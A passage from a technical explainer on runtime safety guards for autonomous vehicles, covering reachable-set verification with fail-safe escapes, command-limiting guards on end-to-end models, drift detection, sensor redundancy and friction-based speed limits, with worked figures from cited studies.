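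The prediction uses reachable sets. A road user's reachable set contains every position and speed it could have at a given time, starting from its measured position and speed with an allowance for sensor error. These sets grow quickly. If a car can speed up or slow down by 8 m/s², its possible positions along the road span 8 m after one second and 32 m after two. Pek and colleagues therefore assume at first that nobody reverses in a lane, accelerates beyond a set speed or moves into a lane that runs the other way. If a driver breaks one of these rules, the layer drops that rule for that driver and predicts a larger area.

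Even with these restrictions, almost any long plan would eventually cross an area that someone might occupy. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (2021), avoid this by verifying only the start of a plan, together with an escape:

1. The planner proposes a comfortable path based on what other road users will most likely do.
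2. The safety layer finds the last point on that path from which the car could still escape a collision.
3. From that point it plans a fail-safe trajectory, an emergency manoeuvre that ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.
4. If the start of the path and the escape both avoid every predicted area, the car may follow them. If not, it keeps to the last plan that passed, including its escape.

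This too gives a proof by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which counts as safe. In each later cycle it either has a newly verified plan or still has the old one, whose escape already allowed for everything other road users could lawfully do. If the computer fails to produce a new plan in time, the car can carry out the last escape, which is stored in a separate memory.

The escape can be a stop or a swerve into the next lane, and which needs less room depends on speed. Suppose the car can accelerate at 8 m/s² in any direction and must move 3.5 m sideways to clear a stationary obstacle. Ignoring reaction times, at 25 m/s it needs 39 m to stop but only 23 m to swerve. At 10 m/s it needs about 6 m to stop and 9 m to swerve. The layer tries braking first and allows a swerve only if braking cannot prevent the collision and the next lane is free of every predicted area.

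Pek, Koschi and Althoff tested the layer on two scenarios. In the first, the car was driving at 23 m/s on a motorway, and a slower vehicle in another lane could cut in. Looking four seconds ahead, the layer found an escape onto the hard shoulder. The second used a recorded city scene in which a pedestrian stepped out against a red light 20 m ahead of the car, which was approaching at 13.8 m/s (50 km/h). The car carried out its escape and avoided the pedestrian. The calculations took 16 and 14 milliseconds on a modest computer, which is fast enough to run in real time. Two scenarios provide little evidence of how often the layer would interfere in ordinary traffic.

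Pek and Althoff later tested the method on a BMW 7 Series in dangerous situations, including some in which they generated random steering and acceleration inputs. They also measured how often it intervened in recorded city traffic, and concluded that it did not make the car overly conservative. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to arbitrary urban traffic under the name "legal safety". Althoff said in a TUM press release about that work (2020) that simulations based on everyday traffic showed no loss of driving performance. The method's developers made all of these assessments.

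More comfortable escapes make this design less permissive. They take longer, so the layer has to predict further ahead, and the predicted areas grow. From 20 m/s, a car stops in five seconds at 4 m/s² but needs ten at 2 m/s². *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) reports that overly comfortable escapes are likely to make the car too cautious, and uses 4 m/s² as a compromise.

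Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for relying on other people to follow common-sense rules, which they may not do, and for lacking a formal specification. The second objection is weaker now, because *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies RSS, including its safe distances for cars travelling in the same and in opposite directions. The first objection partly applies to their own method. Their layer adapts after a driver breaks a rule, but the car will still crash if the violation comes too late for any escape. They say the car's operator can then prove that someone else broke the law.

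The Munich layer is also much larger than the guards in the previous section. Its prototype modules run to a few thousand lines of code, compared with 32 for the lidar monitor that Jackson and colleagues verified by hand. Pek and colleagues think the modules are small enough for automated tools to check. The layer lets developers change the planner without certifying it again. *SanDRA* (2025) uses the same approach with a language model as the decision-maker, and calculates fail-safe solutions in parallel with the model's choices.

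### Limiting the commands of an end-to-end model

An end-to-end driving model may not produce a separate plan for a guard to check. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that instead checks the model's final output, its driving command. The team, from the Universidad de Antioquia in Colombia and King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, added the guard to an existing model, TransFuser v6, without retraining it.

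They write each command as two numbers between −1 and 1. The first, *u*, runs from full braking to full throttle, and the second, *s*, is the steering. Five rules limit these numbers:

- Collision: do not drive into an obstacle on the planned path.
- Speed: stay below an urban speed limit.
- Red light: stop at the line.
- Pedestrians: yield to anyone who is in the crossing area ahead or about to enter it.
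- Steering: do not steer so sharply that the tyres lose grip.

The first four rules limit *u*. The red-light rule shows how a distance becomes a command. If the stop line is *d* metres away and the car can brake at *b*, the highest speed from which it can still stop is

*v*ₛₜₒₚ = √(2*bd*)

With 20 m left and braking of 5 m/s², the highest speed from which the car can stop in time is 14.1 m/s. The guard subtracts the car's actual speed from this figure, divides by a scaling constant and restricts the result to between −1 and 1. If the car is travelling at 16 m/s and the constant is 4 m/s, the limit is −0.46, so the car must brake at nearly half strength or more. When the detector is unsure about the light, the guard applies a weaker restriction instead of stopping the car abruptly.

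The steering limit shrinks with the square of the speed, so a car going twice as fast may turn the wheel only a quarter as far, down to a fixed minimum. The collision rule uses an RSS-style stopping distance but assumes no acceleration during the response time, which is reasonable for a guard that controls the throttle itself. With the figures from the earlier example, the rule would require 52 m instead of 58 m.

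The guard then picks the permitted command closest to the one the model proposed. Let *x*₀ be the proposed pair of numbers and *C* the set of pairs that satisfy every rule. The guard sends the pair *x* in *C* that minimises ½‖*x* − *x*₀‖², half the squared distance between the two. Because each rule limits only one of the numbers, the guard moves any number that breaks its limit back to that limit and leaves the others unchanged. If the model proposes *u* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.1 in the red-light example, the guard sends −0.46 and 0.1.

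The guard's arithmetic is simple, but it takes its object detections, map of the scene and planned path from the same network whose commands it checks. If the network misses a red light, the guard may miss it too. Radar provides some protection, because the collision rule brakes for any solid object on the planned path, even one the network has not recognised. But when the planned path swings around an obstacle, the guard checks a narrower corridor so that it does not block the manoeuvre, and it then relies on the network to have left enough room to pass.

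### What the simulator test found

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard in the CARLA driving simulator on the Fail2Drive benchmark, which has 100 pairs of routes covering 17 types of rare hazard. The routes are about 219 m long on average. Both routes in a pair have the same hazard on the same road, but one uses objects and layouts like those in the training data and the other uses unfamiliar ones. The team ran each route three times.

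| Measure | Familiar, no guard | Familiar, with guard | Unfamiliar, no guard | Unfamiliar, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes completed cleanly | 93.3% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Harmonic mean of the two | 91.7 | 89.4 | 74.8 | 80.6 |

The driving score measures progress along the route, with points deducted for each infraction. On unfamiliar scenes, the guard raised the success rate by 10.6 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 15%. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% to 3.0% of routes, with fixed parts of the scene from 15.0% to 7.7%, and with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. These percentages represent few events, and over 300 runs the pedestrian figures amount to 19 collisions without the guard and 9 with it.

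The guard also slowed the cars down. The share of routes on which the car drove too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and timeouts rose by between 5 and 8 percentage points. On familiar scenes, where the model already drove well, the guard mostly hindered it. The loss was larger on Bench2Drive, a second benchmark of familiar situations, where the success rate fell from 99.0% to 94.8% and the driving score from 94.5 to 89.

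Patiño Idarraga and colleagues attribute part of this to the driving score, because a car that crashes late in a route can score higher than one that waits for a gap that never opens. They want benchmarks to treat a cautious stop and a collision as different kinds of outcome. This criticism is fair, but some stops can still cause harm.

The comparison is also weakened because the team ran the guarded model themselves but took the unguarded scores from the benchmark's public leaderboard. Both used the same trained network and test rules, but a difference between the two set-ups could account for part of the change. Still, all three kinds of collision fell, as one would expect from a guard that can only slow the car or limit its steering.

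In one case, the model planned a route into the oncoming lane, and no permitted command would have followed it. The limits on *u* always allow full braking, so the guard stopped the car, and the run ended in a timeout instead of a collision. A person would have steered back, or waited for a gap and then gone round. The guard only adjusts the command it receives and cannot plan another route, so the car stayed stopped as long as the model kept producing the same path.

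The three methods differ most in what has to be true for their protection to hold:

| Method | What it assumes | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSS following distance | The car in front brakes no harder than a set value | The car never hits the one in front | Long gaps if the values are cautious |
| Reachable sets with a verified escape | Others obey the assumed rules, and the sensors detect everyone in view | The plan and its escape avoid every predicted area | More code and computing, and some good plans rejected |
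| Limits on an end-to-end model's commands | The network and radar report the scene correctly | Each command stays within five limits | Delay, timeouts and lower scores on familiar scenes |

### Correcting a command or handing over control

The guard from KAUST and Antioquia makes the smallest possible correction and leaves the model in control of the car. The Munich layer can switch the car to a complete escape plan. Other research shows where each form of intervention works and fails.

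*REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) applies minimal correction to whole trajectories. It checks the plans of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, against formal versions of Chinese traffic laws. For each plan, it calculates a robustness value, which measures how far the plan is from breaking a law. If the value falls below a threshold, REDriver finds the earliest point at which this happens, works out which quantity would raise the value most, and changes that quantity.

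In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a car is approaching a light that is about to turn red. REDriver moves the position planned for six seconds ahead from 35.85 m back to 28.15 m, further from the junction, and changes no other point. The plan now has the car covering about 3 m in one two-second interval and nearly 17 m in the next, and its last point is still beyond the stop line. REDriver does not account for how the quantities in a plan depend on one another, because it treats Apollo's planner as a black box. Sun and colleagues say that accounting for this would essentially mean rebuilding the planner. They prove that each change raises the robustness value, but not that the car can drive the corrected path or that it avoids a collision.

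Apollo 7.0 ran a hundred times at each of three simulated junctions, chosen because it tended to break the law there. At the best thresholds, lawful runs rose from 40 to 99 at the first junction and from 18 to 96 at the second, but only from 45 to 55 at the third. Heavy traffic at the third junction sometimes made Apollo issue a stop command, which overrides any corrected plan. On average, the check took less than 2.5 milliseconds and moved the planned path by less than a metre.

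At the first two junctions, Apollo broke the law by hesitating at a green light, and REDriver got it moving. A guard that can only slow the car could not have fixed this. However, a guard that moves a car forward needs accurate information about what is in the junction, and Sun and colleagues assume that the sensor data are accurate.

The results were also sensitive to the threshold. At the second junction, with a threshold of 0.9, REDriver changed under 4% of the plans and 96 runs were lawful. At 1.0, it changed 43% of the plans and only 35 runs were lawful. Many good plans have a robustness value of exactly 1, so the higher threshold made REDriver change them unnecessarily. Minimal correction therefore does not guarantee little interference, because a badly chosen threshold can trigger hundreds of small changes.

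*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes a monitor that simulates the next few steps of a high-level command before the car carries it out. If the command would leave the car unsafe or unable to finish its journey, the monitor rejects it and hands control to a simpler controller, which keeps to the lane and slows down.

Researchers injected faults that made the planner skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or waste its travel budget, and tested each method in 108 simulator runs. The faulty planner completed its mission in 44% of runs, and adding a look-ahead monitor raised this to 73%. With a conventional Simplex-type safety monitor, which checks only for driving hazards, the rate stayed at 44%. This shows that a guard enforces only the bounds engineers have written down. It is not evidence against Simplex as protection from crashes,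 because most of these faults never put the car in physical danger.

The timing of the hand-over mattered more than the number of interventions. One monitor in the test checked only whether the mission was in trouble at that moment. It handed over to the fallback controller about 30 times per run, but only 44% of missions were completed. Missions often failed because it acted too late to save them. The look-ahead monitor handed over about five times per run.

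A hand-over can also require a person. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes a parcel-delivery project that used a safe zone around the vehicle, based on its speed and steering angle. If lidar detected an obstacle in the zone, or the camera images became too blurred, the vehicle made an emergency stop. Only a safety driver, who could be at a remote control centre, could release the brake. The driver could then drive the vehicle remotely or let it continue at reduced speed with a smaller safe zone. This frees a car that would otherwise be stuck with no permitted command, but somebody has to be available whenever a vehicle stops.

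Correction works when the car can get back within a bound by doing slightly less of what it was already doing. For example, it can obey a speed limit by following the same route more slowly. When the plan itself is wrong, as with the route into the oncoming lane, reducing each command only delays the problem, and the car needs another plan. The Munich design prepares one in advance, which is its main advantage over a guard that starts looking for an alternative only after the car crosses a limit.

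### Checkers in production vehicles

It is difficult to say which of these methods production vehicles use. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned driving systems, excludes purely proprietary systems whose developers published too little technical detail to compare them. It lists safety assurance while driving among the field's open problems.

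The validation layer in Waymo's robotaxis is in the same position as the Munich layer, but it is AI-based, so a proof like the one for following distance would not cover it. Mobileye's 2017 paper gives the rules and the proof in full but leaves the braking and response values for regulators to decide, so readers cannot use it to work out what distance a Mobileye-equipped car on the road today would keep.

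## Checking behaviours that have no definable boundary

Merging into dense traffic, yielding to a pedestrian who may step out and obeying a police officer's gestures all depend on what another person intends, so no formula can fully bound them. Engineers can catch some errors in these behaviours, but only indirectly. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) explains that a car on the road has no ground truth, meaning no independently known correct answer to compare with its own. A monitor has to look for signs of error, such as conflicting readings from two sensors, an object that seems to move in a physically impossible way or a prediction that changes for no visible reason.

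### Impossible values and drifting outputs

The simplest check rejects values that cannot be right, such as a pedestrian moving at 90 km/h or a planned path that starts 20 m away from the car. During a merge, it would reject a path that needs sharper steering than the car can manage, but it would accept any smooth path into a gap that is too small.

A slower check looks at outputs in bulk. If a car's merges used gaps averaging 45 m in spring and 30 m in autumn, something has changed, even if no single merge looked wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues list four faults that monitoring a learned component's outputs can reveal (the driving examples are illustrations):

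- The training data had the wrong distribution, so the outputs lean towards one answer. A detector trained in city centres might report too many pedestrians on country roads.
- The model relies on features that are irrelevant or rare in the real world, such as a link between a van's colour and its driver's willingness to give way.
- Training left out part of the data pipeline, so the model depends on another component in a way nobody knew about. A change to the camera's image compression might then shift every distance estimate.
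- The model no longer fits the world. Other drivers might learn that automated cars always give way, and start cutting in.

To detect such changes, software compares recent data with a reference set. One common measure, the population stability index, sorts both sets into bins. If *eᵢ* is the share of the reference data in bin *i* and *aᵢ* the share of the recent data, the index is

PSI = Σ (*aᵢ* − *eᵢ*) ln(*aᵢ* / *eᵢ*)

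and software usually raises an alarm above 0.2. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested this index and four other detectors on census records. In one test, each day's records came from the reference set itself, so every alarm was false. With 50 records a day, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 it did so on about 12 days, and with 250 on fewer than one. Chance probably explains this, because ten bins and 50 records give an average index of about 0.18 when nothing has changed.

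The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gave a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 and detected the larger shifts on up to 90% of days. Another detector gave almost no false alarms but also missed almost every shift. These rates come from census records and will not carry over to driving, but checking driving behaviour will also require a large sample. A car that merges ten times a day takes 20 days to produce 200 merges. A fleet can pool its data and find a change within hours, but this protects only later journeys and cannot stop the merge in progress.

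Some changes are also harmless. For example, a car may rightly leave longer gaps in winter. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, notes that checks on data distributions don't require correct answers but may detect shifts that do not affect performance. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, base the alarm on disagreement between predictive models instead. They report few false alarms from harmless shifts in tests on standard benchmarks and hospital data.

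### Comparing a path with the model's stated intention

Some driving models now produce a sentence of reasoning with each path. NVIDIA's open model Alpamayo 1.5, released in March 2026, outputs text such as "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red", followed by a path for the next 6.4 seconds. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) uses the sentence as a specification for the path. A monitor can then check whether the path changes lane when the sentence calls for it, without needing a definition of every safe lane change.

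They ran the model in a simulator that reconstructs scenes from real drives, and collected 150 sentences, each paired with a path. Annotators first judged each sentence without looking at the path. To count as reliable, a sentence had to describe the scene correctly, propose a safe manoeuvre and give a reason that supported it. Only 100 passed. Of the 50 that failed, 43 made a claim the images did not support, such as a vehicle "directly ahead" that was in the next lane.

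Reliability also varied with the manoeuvre. Annotators accepted 61 of 75 sentences about lane keeping and 40 of 52 about following another vehicle, but only 16 of 42 about lane changes and 3 of 8 about yielding. The check is therefore least reliable for lane changes and yielding, the behaviours that most need a substitute for a boundary.

Annotators found that 26 of the 100 reliable sentences did not match their paths. These mismatches are difficult to detect automatically because a path is a list of positions, and a car following a bend can appear to be changing lane. In one case the sentence called for a nudge to the left, and the path ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's original heading. But the lane curved right, and the car had correctly moved left within it, from 0.96 m right of the lane's centre to 0.54 m left of it.

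Yu and colleagues compared three monitors. The first matched fixed phrases to types of motion. The other two had a language model score the match from 1 to 5, and raised an alarm at 1 or 2. The table shows their results with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. Recall is the share of real mismatches that the monitor caught, precision is the share of its alarms that were right, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

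| Monitor | Mismatches caught, of 26 | False alarms, of 74 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrases | 9 | 13 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Language model, path only | 18 | 15 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Language model, path and lane position | 21 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Alpamayo can produce a new path ten times a second, but most judges are much slower. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took a median of 3.75 seconds per path. Yu and colleagues did not time Opus 5.5. A model that outputs probabilities instead of text took 0.10 seconds, but its F1 score was only 0.65.

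A path that matches its stated intention can still be dangerous. One of the unreliable sentences was "Nudge left to overtake the lead vehicle", although a car was approaching in the opposing lane. A path that followed this instruction would pass the check and risk a head-on collision. Even among the reliable sentences, two of the nine unsafe paths matched their stated intention, and 19 of the 26 mismatches were harmless. The best monitor flagged the other seven unsafe paths, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones.

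Those figures also depend on people having removed the 50 unreliable sentences, which came with eight of the 17 unsafe paths in the full set, and a car on the road has nobody to do that. A match is a poor reason to proceed, but a mismatch is a good enough reason to slow down or plan again, since 27% of the inconsistent paths were unsafe compared with 3% of the consistent ones.

### Comparing sensors with a predicted scene

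A different check starts by predicting each sensor's next reading from the car's model of its surroundings. If the model contains a parked van 30 m ahead and the car moves forward 1 m, the lidar should return points at 29 m.

Bloomfield and colleagues explain how to interpret a difference between sensor readings and the model's predictions. If only one sensor or one related group, such as the front cameras, departs from the prediction, the fault is probably in the sensor, and the others can update the model. If the error persists, the cause may be external, such as low sun dazzling the cameras. If many sensors depart from the prediction together, the world has probably changed, perhaps because a pedestrian has appeared. When the car cannot tell a cyclist from a pedestrian, it can keep both possibilities open and choose an action that is safe for either.

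*Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026) applies the idea to a neural network that estimates another vehicle's position, size and heading from radar. From these estimates, a physical model calculates which edges of the vehicle the radar should detect, how strong the reflections should be and what signal the turning wheels should add. The software then measures how much this pattern differs from the real one and rotates the estimated vehicle to improve the fit. On 1,192 real radar frames, this made the estimated headings about 19% more accurate.

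Heading matters in a merge because it gives an early sign that another car is moving into the same gap. But the method starts with a vehicle that the network has already detected, so it cannot find one that the network missed. Even an accurate picture of the road does not show whether the driver behind will make room.

#### The majority-vote calculation

When one sensor misses an object, the car relies on its others. Bloomfield and colleagues give an example in which five independent sensors each have precision and recall of 0.9, and their majority verdict scores 0.991 on both.

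The recall figure is correct if the misses are independent. The majority detects an object when at least three of the five sensors do, which has a probability of

0.9⁵ + 5(0.9⁴)(0.1) + 10(0.9³)(0.1²) = 0.590 + 0.328 + 0.073 = 0.991

Precision also depends on how common the object is. The precision of 0.991 holds if the object is present in half of all frames, in which case each sensor reports it in 10% of the empty frames and a majority does so in 0.86% of them. Suppose the same sensors are used on a road where only one frame in 100 contains a pedestrian. In 10,000 frames, the majority detects about 99 of the 100 pedestrians but also reports about 85 who are not there, so its precision falls to 0.54.

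Recall falls when the sensors fail together. Suppose each of the five sensors still misses 10% of objects overall, but all five miss the same 5%, perhaps because nothing like those objects was in any of their training data. Each sensor then misses 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3%, of the remaining objects. If those misses are independent, the majority vote detects 99.87% of the remaining objects, so its overall recall is 0.95 × 0.9987 = 0.949. It misses about 5.1% of all objects, six times the 0.86% it would miss if all the sensors' failures were independent, although each sensor tested alone would give the same result in both cases.

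Bloomfield and colleagues ask for evidence that failures are independent or, more realistically, for a limit on how far the failures depend on one another. They expect rain to cause different errors in different sensors, so that comparing the sensors would reveal the errors. Unfamiliar objects worry them more, because every sensor may fail to identify them.

#### How independent sensors are

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how strongly errors are correlated between small image classifiers. Even when the networks had separate training data and different designs, the correlation was close to 0.60. If two networks each fail on 10% of images, a correlation of 0.60 means that both fail on 6.4% of them, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Giving each network a different view of the same object helped more than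 training them separately, but their errors were still far from independent. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks perform worse.

These were toy images, and a camera and a radar differ far more than two views of a digit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that real sensors fail in different situations because of their physics. Bad weather affects a camera but has little effect on radar, while stray metal objects can confuse radar but are unlikely to affect a camera. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but a camera tends to miss objects in it, while lidar may detect objects that aren't there. The argument is persuasive for weather and reflections. However, they have a strong incentive to make this assumption, because without it they would have to test the system for more than a billion hours of driving.

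Physical limits do not protect against faults that arise after the measurement. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes frozen frames and delays that corrupt a sensor's data before the car combines it with data from other sensors. Calibration errors shift the positions of objects while each sensor still appears to work normally.

A system that combines sensor readings can also discard a correct one. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes a case in which radar detects an obstacle and the camera misses it. If the system gives priority to the camera, it treats the radar detection as false and drives on as if the road were empty. Engineers could let any one sensor trigger the brakes, but this would increase false braking. If five independent sensors each reported an obstacle that isn't there in 10% of empty frames,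 at least one would do so in 41% of them.

### A second model as checker and rescuer

None of these checks finds a better path once the car has rejected one. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that tries to both check paths and find alternatives. A separate detector builds a picture of the scene, and a program with fixed rules scores each path that the driving model proposes. If no path passes, a general-purpose language model that can interpret images (Claude Opus 5 in the main tests) selects one of 15 manoeuvres, such as waiting, creeping forward, reversing or passing on the left. Conventional code works out the exact path, and the same rules score it. If the path fails, the language model receives the reasons and selects again. After three failed attempts, the car brakes.

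The score is

*N* × *D* × *P* × (5*T* + 5*E* + 2*L*) / 12

and a path needs at least 0.43 to pass. *N* is zero if the rules predict a collision, *D* is zero if the path leaves the road, and *P* is zero if it comes too close to a pedestrian, so any of these rejects the path outright. *T* stands for time to collision, *E* for progress and *L* for lane keeping, each with a maximum of 1. A path that fails on time to collision with another vehicle can still score 7/12, or 0.58, and pass.

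The team tested the system on Fail2Drive, the benchmark that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues used for their guard. The table shows the effect of adding each part to the driving model SparseDriveV2, averaged over familiar and unfamiliar routes.

| Set-up | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| Rule-based check added | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| Better scene information added | 74.0% | 0.050 |
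| Recovery manoeuvres added | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| Full system with the simulator's true scene | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The rules alone removed almost four-fifths of the collisions but often left the car stuck. Recovery manoeuvres got it moving again but led to nearly three times as many collisions as braking. BridgeDrive, a stronger driving model, gained less. Its success rate rose from 75.0% to 85.3% on unfamiliar routes and only from 95.0% to 95.3% on familiar ones.

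On a subset of the routes, the full system raised the success rate from 63.8% to 83.8%, while a monitor based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety lowered it to 55.6%. The comparison is unfair to the simpler monitor, because a guard can normally enforce its decision. Here, the monitor's braking could replace the driving model's path only if braking also scored higher on the scale above, which rewards progress. In one run, animals crossed the road, braking scored lower than the original path, and the car hit them.

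#### Assuring the checker

The language model can only propose a manoeuvre, and the rules determine whether the car may carry it out. This division is sensible because engineers can inspect the rules. But the rules depend on a learned detector, whose errors lower the success rate. In the table, the rate rises by another seven points when the rules use the true scene instead of the detector's output. When BridgeDrive is the driving model, the detector is an adapted version of the same model, so both may miss the same things.

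With SparseDriveV2, the rules check only the end of a path against the map, so a path that cuts across a pavement could pass if it ends in a lane. They also predict other vehicles' movements as if each driver kept the steering and pedals unchanged, so in a dense merge they predict the driver behind no better than a simple guard does.

The tests also do not establish that the system would respond in time, because the simulator paused while the language model chose a manoeuvre. In a separate timing test, Opus 5 took a median of 4.7 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel about 65 m. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges this and calls for independent low-level safety control in any real deployment.

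The collision rate also depended on the language model, rising from 0.145 to 0.210 per route with the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. In one run, Qwen misjudged the motion of a vehicle blocking the road, and the car switched between creeping and swerving before it collided. Replacing the language model therefore means gathering the safety evidence again.

### Removing the behaviour

Engineers can also design the service so that the car seldom needs the behaviour. If a car cannot merge reliably into dense traffic, its route planner can treat certain slip roads as closed and use junctions with traffic lights instead. This makes journeys longer, but engineers do not have to define a safe merge.

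Bloomfield and colleagues recommend limiting a system's use when a hazard analysis finds no feasible control, along with redesigning the system or reconsidering whether its risk is tolerable. For a new environment, they suggest strictly defining where the system may operate and having its operators review that definition before each mission. The same approach works for single manoeuvres, as in *AutoAgent0*, where the software removes swerves from the language model's list when the car is moving slower than 1 m/s. Reliability figures like those for Alpamayo could help engineers decide what to remove, but Yu and colleagues chose their scenes for variety, so the figures do not describe ordinary driving.

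A restricted route removes only the situations that its planners foresee. Roadworks can force a merge on a road that normally has none, and a police officer can direct traffic at any junction. In such cases, the car needs a way to stop and request help.

In the parcel-delivery project that Aniculaesei and colleagues describe, only a safety driver, who could be working remotely, could release the vehicle after an emergency stop. Because a person made that judgement, the engineers did not have to define when restarting was safe.

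Staffing then limits how many cars can operate. If 100 cars each ask for help once every two hours and each request takes three minutes, an average of 2.5 operators are busy at any time. But if a power cut turns off the traffic lights and 40 cars ask at once, most of them will block the road while they wait. Remote help is also too slow for a merge. At 20 m/s, a car covers the last 150 m of a slip road in 7.5 seconds, which leaves an operator almost no time to understand the scene.

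### Choosing a substitute and recording what remains

The choice depends on whether the service needs the behaviour and how long the car can wait:

1. If the service can run without the behaviour, remove it from the routes or from the planner's options, and plan a safe stop for the times when it arises anyway.
2. If the car needs the behaviour but can wait somewhere safe, make it stop and ask a person.
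3. If the car has to act within seconds, enforce the outer limits that exclude certain collisions, check the scene with sensors that the planner does not use, and keep an escape ready. A mismatch with the stated intention, or an objection from a second model, can make the car slow down or plan again. Agreement should never let it cross an outer limit.
4. In every case, monitor the outputs of the whole fleet for drift.

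Bloomfield and colleagues insist that engineers must understand which types of error a monitor does not detect. A written record makes this practical. For each behaviour, it should state which errors no check covers, how often they are likely to occur, what evidence supports the estimate and who accepted the risk. It should also list the changes that would require a new review, such as a retrained model or a new city. The table shows how the first part of the record might look for three of the behaviours that failed the earlier tests.

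| Behaviour | Main measure | Checks that still apply | What remains unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging into dense traffic | Avoid the slip roads where it is common | Collision limits; a second set of sensors on the target lane | Forced merges that depend on another driver making room |
| Yielding to a pedestrian about to cross | Lower speed where people stand near the kerb | Braking for anyone in the path; comparison between sensors | A person who steps out within the stopping distance |
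| Obeying a police officer's gestures | Stop and ask a remote operator | Collision limits while the car waits and moves off | An officer whom the car does not recognise |

The last entry is the hardest to reduce, because if the car classifies the officer as an ordinary pedestrian, nothing triggers a request for help.

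## Calculating a safe speed for grip and visibility

Speed is easy to check, but its bound changes with the weather. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of braking that prevents a collision in normal conditions but comes too late on a snowy road. To calculate the bound, engineers can start from the driving instructors' rule that a driver should always be able to stop within the distance they can see is clear.

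### Stopping within the clear distance

A car travelling at speed *v* covers a distance *vt* during its response time *t*. It then brakes at a rate *a* and needs a further *v*²/2*a* to stop. At the highest safe speed, the two distances add up to the clear distance *d*:

*vt* + *v*²/2*a* = *d*

Solving for *v* gives the speed ceiling:

*v* = −*at* + √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*)

On a level, straight road, grip limits *a* to the friction coefficient *μ* times gravitational acceleration *g* (9.81 m/s²). The response time runs from when an obstacle becomes detectable to when the brakes reach full force. The red-light rule in the guard that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues built uses the same relation but omits the response time and subtracts a buffer from the distance. With 20 m left and braking of 5 m/s², the relation allows 51 km/h without a response time and 36 km/h with a response time of 1 second.

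The clear distance ends where something blocks the view, or at the car's detection range if that is shorter. Detection range depends on the target. If the sensors can recognise a lorry at 200 m but a person in dark clothing at only 60 m, the guard has to use 60 m wherever a person might be on the road. The formula assumes a stationary obstacle, but on a single-track road an oncoming car also needs room to stop, so each car can count on only half the clear distance.

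### Friction on real roads

The friction coefficient depends on both the tyres and the road. Rough values are 0.7 to 0.9 on dry asphalt, 0.4 to 0.7 on wet asphalt, 0.2 to 0.3 on packed snow and 0.05 to 0.15 on ice. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.8 for dry roads, 0.4 for wet roads and 0.2 for snow, chosen to match a driving simulator. It does not test ice. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) gives a car on ice a braking rate of 0.05 to 0.1 *g*, which corresponds to a coefficient of 0.05 to 0.1.

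The table gives the ceiling in km/h for a response time of 1 second.

| Clear distance | *μ* = 0.7 (dry) | *μ* = 0.4 (wet) | *μ* = 0.2 (snow) | *μ* = 0.1 (ice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 46 | 38 | 29 | 22 |
| 50 m | 73 | 59 | 44 | 32 |
| 100 m | 111 | 88 | 65 | 47 |
| 200 m | 166 | 129 | 94 | 68 |

The earlier ceiling of 70 km/h on a motorway in heavy rain is therefore right if the friction coefficient is 0.4 and the car can see about 68 m ahead. Halving the clear distance always lowers the ceiling more than halving the grip does, because the car covers a larger share of a short distance before it starts to brake. A quicker response helps most on a dry road. With 50 m clear, cutting the response time to half a second raises the ceiling by 10 km/h at a coefficient of 0.7, but by less than 2 km/h at 0.1.

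If the guard uses a friction coefficient of 0.4 but the real value is 0.2, a car travelling at the 59 km/h ceiling will hit an obstacle 50 m away at 41 km/h. Such errors are likely because friction changes over short distances as well as with the weather. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026) notes that friction can vary drastically, especially in colder climates with snow and ice. Koopman and colleagues point out that an average over a kilometre of road is of little use because stopping depends on the surface under each tyre while the car is braking.

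### Curves, slopes and standing water

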